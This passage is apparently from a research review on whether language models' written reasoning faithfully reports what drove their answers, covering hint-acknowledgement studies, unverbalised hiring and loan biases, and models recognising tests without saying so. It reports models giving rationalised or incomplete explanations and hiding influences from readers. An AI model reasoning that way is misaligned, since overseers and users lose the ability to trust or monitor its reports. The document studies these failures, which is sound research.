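| Take in the second number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine it with the first | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels are approximate, so 59 counts as "near 57" in one row and "near 60" in the next. Neither route is enough alone, but together they give 95, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 and the next closest is 85.

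The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method children learn at school. This is partly accurate, since the model had combined the 6 with the 9. But the routes the researchers traced contain no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens, and the model did not mention estimating the size of the sum. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation, and found that it used the same features.

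Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever internal changes improved its predictions. Nothing in this process connects the two skills. The model's explanation fails Nisbett and Wilson's test for self-knowledge, because anyone who had been to school could have given the same one without seeing the model.

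Good causal evidence supports the last-digit route. The same features were active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the right answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives another account in which a model adds in parallel rather than by schoolbook carrying. The model finds the remainders of a sum after division by 2, by 5 and by 10, which for 6 + 8 are 0, 4 and 4.

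The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The trace also describes the substitute model, which only approximates Claude, so the evidence that Claude doesn't carry a 1 is weaker than the evidence that it uses the two routes.

The model described carrying the 1 after it had answered 95, so the description could not have helped produce that answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, later forward passes could have used the 15 and the 1. The description might then have been a true account of how the model reached the total, though it would still have left out how the model got 15.

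### Tests of whether the answer depends on the text

Researchers can alter a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, without tracing the model's features. Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard versions of this test. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short by current standards, averaging four sentences.

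Their simplest test was truncation. They cut each chain after every sentence in turn, starting from no reasoning at all, and made the model answer from what was left. If it gives the same answer from the first sentence as from the whole chain, the later sentences did not change its mind. *LIFT* (2025) turns this into a score for each step:

s(i) = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, a the answer, and r₁ to rₙ the steps of the reasoning. The score for step i is the drop in the answer's log-probability when that step and all later steps are removed. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full chain. If the probability is only 0.3 without step 3 and the later steps, the score for step 3 is about 1.1. If it is 0.88 without them, the score is about 0.02, and those steps were hardly needed.

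Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of a model's reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share of the population with at least four is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not an answer option, and chose 4.67%.

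The table gives results for five of the eight sets. Both dependence scores measure how often the answer differed from the original when the researchers cut the chain short or inserted an error at different points. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence (truncation) | Dependence (inserted error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
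| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra but less than 10% of the time on the science questions, so most of the reasoning on the science questions was written after the answer was effectively fixed. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the model's answers but hardly improved them, which shows that a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

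The paraphrase test checks whether the wording of a chain carries information that a human reader would miss. For instance, a particular phrase could encode information that the model uses in later passes. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the start of each chain without seeing the question, then had the original model finish the chain. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit seems to have come from the meaning of the text rather than its phrasing.

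These tests are easy to over-interpret. If truncating the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the reasoning may still be accurate, because the model may have carried out the same steps internally and then written them down. An inserted error can also leave the answer unchanged because the model detected and corrected it, which it could only do by attending closely to the chain. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to check their tests against. Their results are best read as measuring how much a model relies on its text, which is only one part of faithfulness.

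How much the answer relies on the written reasoning also depends on the model. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than the one with 175 billion to change its answer after reasoning. In a separate test on addition, the answer was more likely to be the same with and without reasoning when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A larger model can do more in one pass, so its answer may not depend on a chain of thought that a smaller model would need.

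### Tasks that writing makes harder

Reasoning lowered accuracy only on HellaSwag, from 71% to 66%. The task there is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text, which people find very easy. The model may have recognised the right ending and then switched to a wrong one while reasoning, though the result doesn't establish this.

Psychologists have found comparable effects in people. For example, describing a face in words can make it harder to pick out later. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step*, used such findings to predict where step-by-step reasoning would make language models less accurate, and found that it did on several of the tasks they chose. These included face recognition and implicit pattern learning, in which the model sees strings of letters that follow a hidden rule and judges whether new strings fit. In both tasks, the useful information is hard to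 put into words, and written reasoning may lead a model to rely on the parts it can describe.

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to reason in writing, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current models. But the explanation would apply to many photographs. The overall look of a landscape is about as hard to describe as a face, and a model that reasons only from details it can name could do worse than one that answers immediately. Goedecke found that a long prompt did not improve o3's guesses, but that doesn't test this possibility, because o3 wrote a chain of thought with or without the prompt.

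### How much models now do without writing

A model needs its chain of thought only for what it can't do silently, without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) therefore uses the amount a model can do silently as one of two indicators of how well an overseer could follow the model by reading its reasoning. The other is how much the model can control what its chain of thought contains.

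OpenAI found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately after its initial training. Some changes to the network's architecture also improved this ability. Later training, by reinforcement learning or on model-generated text, could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators, but concludes from them that chains of thought will become less useful for oversight as models become more intelligent.

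draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without written reasoning. The post urges every leading developer to publish a time horizon for its models when they write no reasoning. A time horizon expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Developers improve many things at once between models, so a correlation across models can't isolate perplexity as the cause. But the trend agrees with what Lanham and colleagues saw in 2023, when the larger model relied less on its text.

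The depth argument also depends on the model's architecture. A looped language model sends its vectors through the same n layers several times before it writes a token. With L loops, each token gets L × n layers of processing, so the model can carry out a longer chain of dependent steps before writing it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites findings that GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, can solve complex reasoning tasks with no chain of thought, and draganover points to press reports that Astra is looped.

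The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let an overseer follow a model are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

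### Looking for cues in a chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) finds that a chain of thought can fail to show what a monitor is looking for even when the model needs that chain. This could happen at three of the several levels of necessity the paper distinguishes. The experiments altered the reasoning of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families to test a claim some researchers have made, roughly that the worrying chains are rationalisations and that chains a model needs can be monitored.

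Suppose a model estimates the latitude of a photograph from the length of a shadow, and has to write out the arithmetic to get it right. It also has to choose between the northern and southern hemispheres, and does so from the vegetation, which it never mentions. The written reasoning is necessary, because cutting the arithmetic would change the answer, but it omits a cue that could move the guess by thousands of kilometres.

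To test whether a model used a cue in a picture, researchers have to change the picture, because editing the written reasoning only tests whether the model used the text. Suppose a model writes "The soil is red and traffic keeps left, so this is Kenya." If researchers delete the words about soil, later passes can still use the red soil in the picture. If the answer remains "Kenya", the words were unnecessary, but the soil itself may have been decisive. If researchers instead change "red" to "grey" and the answer becomes "Iceland", the model has followed the text, but that is not evidence that it had used the colour before writing it down.

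A single forward pass produces the word "Kenya", and that pass can draw on the written cues, the image, and anything earlier passes computed but didn't write down. Later passes can read the name and look for details that support it. The reasons written before the name are therefore somewhat more likely to be real causes than those written after it. But the model may have already favored Kenya when it chose which details to list, just as Claude had "fight" ready before it wrote the rest of the line.

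A cue's absence from the written reasoning is informative only if the model would have had to write the cue down to use it. This is most plausible when using the cue takes several steps, such as reading a phone number on a van, separating out the area code and recalling which region uses it. Soil colour or road texture needs no such steps and can change how likely the model finds each country within a single forward pass. As models do more in each pass, they will be able to use more cues without writing them down.

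Models like o3 can crop and enlarge an image while reasoning, so their chains of thought contain actions as well as text. A crop around a number plate gives later passes a clearer view of the plate, whereas a sentence about the plate may add nothing that the model hadn't already taken from the image. The crop is therefore better evidence that the model got information from the plate, although the answer might have been the same without the crop.

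## Testing whether models mention cues that changed their answers

To find out whether a model reports the cues it uses, researchers need a cue that they know changed its answer. The easiest way to get one is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and compare the model's answers with and without it. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

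### How the planted-hint method works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. In a new conversation, they ask the same question with a hint that points to a different option.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those cases contain reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

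This gives

acknowledgement rate = switches that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted option

Many papers call this number the model's faithfulness, but it covers only one cue. A model could mention every hint and still leave out everything else that influenced it. The method also misses cases in which a hint only made the model more confident in its first answer.

Models sometimes change their answers when someone simply asks again, so a few switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the usual correction, which they take from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues:

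corrected rate = min( acknowledgement rate / α, 1 )

α is the estimated share of the switches that the hint caused, and the minimum caps the result at 100%. The estimate assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options the model didn't choose at first, so the number of switches to unhinted options can be used to estimate how many switches to the hinted one happened by chance.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option 200 times and to the two remaining options a total of 80 times. Chance accounts for about 40 switches per option, so the hint probably caused 160 of the 200, and α is 0.8. If the model acknowledges the hint in 60 of the 200 cases, the raw rate is 30% (60/200) and the corrected rate is 37.5% (60/160). The correction assumes that the hint caused all 60 switches where the model acknowledged it.

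### From the first hints to a comparison of twelve models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the worked examples before a question so that the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but their reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

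Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

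James Chua and Owain Evans reported a higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). The model described the influence of a cue, such as a professor's opinion, 59% of the time.

Young tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, from nine families. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. He used 300 questions from the MMLU set and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option.

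The table gives results for the five hints that consisted of added text. The last two columns give acknowledgement rates under two ways of scoring the same reasoning.

| Hint | What the model sees | Switches | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
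| Metadata | An answer key in tags attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The letter that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer taken from a database without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The sixth hint moved the target answer to position A. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison because it added no text for a keyword search to find.

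With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young thinks training matters more than size, which is plausible, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

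He also suggests that models are reluctant to admit to social pressure, such as deferring to a professor, but more willing to discuss a leaked answer because training has taught them to flag wrongdoing. This explanation fits the last column of the table but not the second-to-last, where the professor's opinion has the highest rate.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The two scoring methods differ mainly in what they count as an acknowledgement. One first searches the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested". If it finds none, it sends the case to a panel of three language models. The other uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depends on the hint. If a model writes "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then reasons to C, the keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence may not.

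In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compares the verdicts case by case. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the keyword method found an acknowledgement in 883 cases where Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened twice. The models had nearly always mentioned the professor, so the disagreement was about whether they had presented the opinion as a reason for their answer.

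Which method is better depends on its purpose. Any mention of a suspicious hint is enough to alert a reader to it. Learning why the model chose C requires an explicit statement in the reasoning that the hint mattered, because a mention followed by an apparently independent argument could be misleading. Young did not have people label the cases, so there is no independent standard for measuring how often either method was wrong.

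The choice of method also affects which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the keyword method but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, but the companion paper gives a rank correlation of 0.67, which is too low to support close comparisons between models.

These rates can vary widely. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39%, while Young got 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge and 94.8% with the keyword method. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies. A later replication, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, found that the choice of judge also matters. When Claude 3 Opus scored DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the result was close to Chen and colleagues' 39%, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found far more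 acknowledgements in the same texts.

### Private reasoning and the final answer

Young also counted hint-related keywords separately in the models' reasoning and final answers. On average, keywords appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of answers. The gap was largest in models such as GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, where keywords appeared in 93.0% of reasoning traces and 0.0% of answers. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1, at 95.5% and 72.5%.

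The counts don't show the systematic suppression that Young describes. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have contained little explanation. A reply of just the letter C, for example, omits the hint and every other reason. To show suppression, Young would have to compare how often the final answers mentioned the hint with how often they mentioned other reasons from the same reasoning trace.

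Keyword matching is crude, but it is unlikely to have produced a gap this large between the reasoning and the final answers. A user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about a hint that the model discussed at length in its reasoning. Two studies of the same model can also disagree because researchers checked the reasoning in one and the final answer in the other.

### Wrong hints, right hints and newer models

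Anthropic has written in its model release reports that recent Claude models hardly use such hints, which would make the test uninformative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. The study, done with an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the six hints from Chen and colleagues on thirty models, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The newer Claude models followed hints less than the older ones, but all still followed some. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a wrong hint conveyed by small black squares in 24% of the cases where it could have switched its answer.

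All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from models switching answers by chance. Researchers can test a right hint only on questions that the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without any hint. The correction for chance switches assumes that they are spread evenly, but they land more often on the right answer. Excluding every question that a model ever answered correctly without a hint reduced the median difference to 19 points.

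A model following a right hint can often find a good argument for the answer and present that instead of mentioning the hint. There may be no good argument for a wrong answer, which would leave the hint as the best reason available. This would explain the rest of the difference, though the replication did not test it.

Studies that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, may therefore overestimate how often models report helpful cues. Most cues that influence a good guess about where a photograph was taken point towards the right country. The model can usually justify its guess with several other details that also fit, without mentioning the one that settled it.

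The GPT-5.6 models, the newest GPT models in the replication, followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them. But for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, the author could read only a summary of the reasoning. The summaries may have omitted hints that the models did discuss, so these results can't be compared with those for models that show their full reasoning.

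Instructing a model to ignore a hint can also make it acknowledge the hint less often. Luo and colleagues told two small open models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed about the answer. The corrected acknowledgement rate fell from 22.5% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 12.0% to zero for Gemma-4-12B. These rates cover only the cases in which a hint still changed the answer, so the models almost never acknowledged the hint when they failed to follow the instruction.

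### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into models' failure to mention hints. A transformer's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any readable account must leave most of it out. They call an account that omits a real influence incomplete, but what it includes may still be accurate. They would call it unfaithful only if it didn't match how the model reached its answer.

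This is partly a dispute about what the word "unfaithful" means. Luo and colleagues also separate explanations that omit real influences from those that cite factors with no influence, but they count both as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava also make the empirical claim that reasoning that never mentions the hint is often part of how the model arrives at the hinted answer.

The experiments mainly used three small models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and three sets of questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the right answer in the examples and the suggested answer in the question. By the usual test, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers.

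They then applied two other tests to those unacknowledged switches. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In the second, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing out its reasoning. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that the model could not forget without changing its answer.

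These tests show that the reasoning, or the knowledge in it, affects the answer, but not that a reader could learn from the reasoning why the model chose that answer. Reasoning can influence an answer without mentioning the hint that led to it, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a value for a cosine to fit the answer a user had suggested.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances to. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly drawn responses mentions it is

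faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the probability that all k responses omit the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models' scores stayed below 0.5. For the other two hints, sampling more responses hardly raised the scores.

They interpret the rise to mean that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the score rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, the score at k = 16 would be 0.89. Gemma's result could therefore come from a model that omits the hint in seven of eight responses, and a user normally reads only one. The difference between hints is more informative, since it suggests that these models can put a professor's opinion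 into words much more readily than a pattern of squares.

The scoring is another weakness. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge, a small language model, with their own labels and found that only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and that it detected only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests with dots and forgotten steps on cases that contained no hint-related words, and their conclusions held. That check doesn't help with the repeated samples, where a single false acknowledgement among sixteen responses counts as a success.

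Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can change the answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let p be the probability the model gives to the hinted option:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

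To measure the indirect effect, they took reasoning that the model had written with the hint present but that didn't mention it, and placed it after the question without the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for every small model on every set of questions. The hint had therefore shaped the reasoning even without being mentioned.

It is less clear which part of the transplanted reasoning influenced the model's answer, because the reasoning may state the hinted answer and the model could copy it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in vision-language models, where suggesting only an answer could help more than supplying reasoning written without the misleading cue. To rule out copying, Zaman and Srivastava would need to remove every statement of the answer from the transplanted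 text.

They repeated parts of the work on Llama-3.3-70B and on Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, using two of the three sets of questions. The models still often failed to acknowledge hints, though the rate of such failures fell to 65% in some cases. The reasoning again carried part of the hint's influence in several settings, but not with every hint. When Qwen was given a metadata hint, the reasoning it wrote made the hinted answer less likely. It is therefore uncertain how far the results apply to the most capable current models.

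A model might also not mention a hint because it has little need to write it down. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that models often answer such questions in under 500 tokens and are unlikely to lose track of a hint in the prompt. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, similarly proposes treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, not as a full account of the model's reasoning.

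Zaman and Srivastava are right that when a model's reasoning omits a hint, this doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false or were written after the fact. But they agree that the planted-hint method measures whether a model reports a known influence, and it still shows that models often change their answers because of a cue and give reasoning that doesn't reveal it. Whether that reasoning is called incomplete or unfaithful makes little difference to a reader who relies on it to find the cue.

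### Hints in text and hints in images

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the method to vision-language models. They used 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture, each outlined by a coloured box, was closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The roughly matching image cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker outline around one object, and the left-right position of the objects.

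Each question came in two versions, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. When a model's answer followed the cue both times, another language model classified its reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning the cue but dismissing it, or not mentioning it.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason acknowledged cues far more often than the other models, which effectively never did. But the models trained to reason still acknowledged image cues less often than text cues. They mentioned a written hint more often than asterisks, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of an outline or the position of an object.

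Some models reasoned towards the correct answer, then abruptly switched to the one the cue suggested. A reader could notice this contradiction even if the model never mentioned the cue. Such contradictions were less common with image cues, so the influence of those cues was also harder to detect this way.

In another test, the models had to classify birds as water birds or land birds, and the background tended to match the type of bird. All the models acknowledged at significant rates that they relied on the background. When they had to say whether a celebrity's hair was blond, gender influenced their answers, because more of the women than the men in the pictures were blond. Many models mentioned gender, but none acknowledged using it.

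The bird result shows that models can report a cue from an image, so the difference between text and images can't be the whole explanation. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge cues that seem reasonable to use. A lake behind a bird is a sensible reason to call it a water bird, but a thick outline is no reason to think an object is close. They don't have a theory for this, but models learn from human explanations, in which people also tend to give respectable reasons. If they are right, a model guessing where someone took a photograph might cite the soil and leave out the blur typical of a particular camera, even if both affected its guess.

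Rahimiakbar and colleagues combined visual and written hints. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of coloured shapes and asked for the colour of one shape. They used 50 pictures for which the model had answered correctly without hints, then added marks to the images that pointed to a wrong option, either alone or with a written suggestion of the same option.

| | Image marks only | Image marks and text |
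|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong option | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Did so without mentioning any hint | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

By the usual measure, the model disclosed hints much more often when the researchers added the text, even though it gave more wrong answers. Of the 49 explanations for those wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the text, three only the marks, five both and six neither. A score that counts a mention of any hint would therefore not show how rarely the model mentioned the marks.

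When both hints were present, the text might have been enough to change the answer, so an explanation that left out the marks did not necessarily omit a cause. The condition with marks alone is clearer because the model had answered all of these questions correctly without them. The marks must therefore have caused most of the 44 errors, yet the model mentioned them in only four. The researchers did not check whether the model could describe the marks when asked, so it is unclear whether it was unable to put them into words or just did not do so.

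Acknowledging a hint did not stop the model from following it either. When the researchers asked it to give visual evidence and acknowledge any hints, errors in which it failed to acknowledge the hint fell from six to none across 40 matched pictures, but it still chose the wrong option for 39 of the 40. The results varied across the four models tested, and the text and image hints also differed in how noticeable they were. The same design works with real photographs if the experimenters supply a location hint.

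### Cues that nobody planted

A model may treat a planted hint, such as a leaked answer key, differently from an ordinary detail of a document. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looks for unacknowledged influences without adding any hint. It compares a model's answers to reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong at least once. The paper found systematic cases in which models altered facts or switched their way of reasoning to support an answer they already favoured.

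Researchers can also vary a detail that the prompt would normally include. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a race and a gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. All the prompts warned against discrimination, and in simple settings the models treated the pairs almost equally. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

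In one of these settings, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10–11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed when the name changed, and found no acknowledgement of race or gender. Some of these changes may have been random, since a model can make different decisions on the same résumé. But chance is unlikely to explain a difference of this size in one direction, so the names probably caused many of them.

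They found further evidence by neutralising the directions that represented race and gender in open models' internal vectors, which brought the differences below 2.5 points. The same intervention reduced a bias that arose when the résumés had no names but mentioned a historically Black college. The models had therefore inferred race from the college and used that inference in their decisions.

An experimenter has to think of a cue, such as race or gender, before testing for it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such cues. A language model reads about 30 applications and proposes details that might affect a decision. For each detail, it writes instructions for making two versions of an application, one with the detail and one without. The target model then decides on hundreds or thousands of these pairs. The method reports an unverbalised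 bias if the detail shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where its two decisions differ.

The test for a shift uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If b applications succeed only with the detail and c succeed only without it, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model approves 130 of 2,500 loan applications only when they include the detail and 70 only when they don't. The statistic is (130 − 70)² / (130 + 70) = 18, which chance would produce about twice in 100,000 trials. The detail raises the approval rate by 60 / 2,500, or 2.4 percentage points. Random flips go equally often in both directions and cancel out, so the test avoids the problem of interpreting individual flips, like those of the 63 résumés. The researchers also set a stricter threshold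 to allow for the number of details tested.

They applied the method to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, and found the race and gender biases that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand, as well as some that nobody had been looking for. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't ask for languages, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Most effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

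Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair with identical financial details, it called the applicant's debt relative to income an insurmountable problem in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other. The debt was a real consideration both times, but religion had affected how much weight the model gave it, and a reader who saw only one version would have no reason to suspect this.

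To test the method, the researchers told a model to follow certain biases either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones. It can still miss any bias that the first language model doesn't suggest, and changing one detail may change others. The judge also sometimes confused mentioning a detail with giving it as a reason. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant, and the judge sometimes counted that as an acknowledgement.

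Balasubramanian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models acknowledge cues more often. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such improvement in loan decisions, where QwQ-32B had the same number of unverbalised biases as a related model without that training. Reinforcement learning may help only with cues that look like hints. Models may also avoid citing race or religion because people consider these unacceptable reasons, which would fit the idea that models report only the cues that seem reasonable to use.

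### Recognising a test without saying so

A model can also respond to signs that someone is testing it. This can make safety tests unreliable, because the model may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually check whether the model writes in its reasoning that it believes it is being tested, but it may recognise a test without writing this down.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results that AISI obtained for two Claude models and Anthropic published. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3%. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The newer model was better at recognising tests when asked, but mentioned them less often during the task.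 The later question may have led Opus 4.6 to look for signs of a test, so the figures don't show how often it had recognised one while working on the task.

Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a record of when this happened. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal vectors before it appeared, using probes, the Jacobian lens and a language model trained to answer questions about another model's vectors. None of these methods worked reliably, even though the model mostly recognised tests by obvious signs, such as the format of an exam question. The artificial training may have changed how the model represents a test, so the methods could do better or worse on models that learned in other ways not to mention tests.

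## Whether a model can describe its own decision rule

A planted hint tests only one cue. Researchers can learn much more by training a decision rule into the model. They assign a weight to each attribute of an option and train the model on choices that follow from those weights, without ever showing it the weights. Then they ask the model how much each attribute counts and compare its answer with its choices.

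### Random weights with a known answer

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They gave preferences to 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

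score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. A negative weight means the character wants less of that attribute. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not guess the weights from what people usually want in a home.

The researchers fine-tuned both models, meaning they trained them further, on 5,000 example choices, 50 for each character. A model may not learn the intended weights exactly, so they had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

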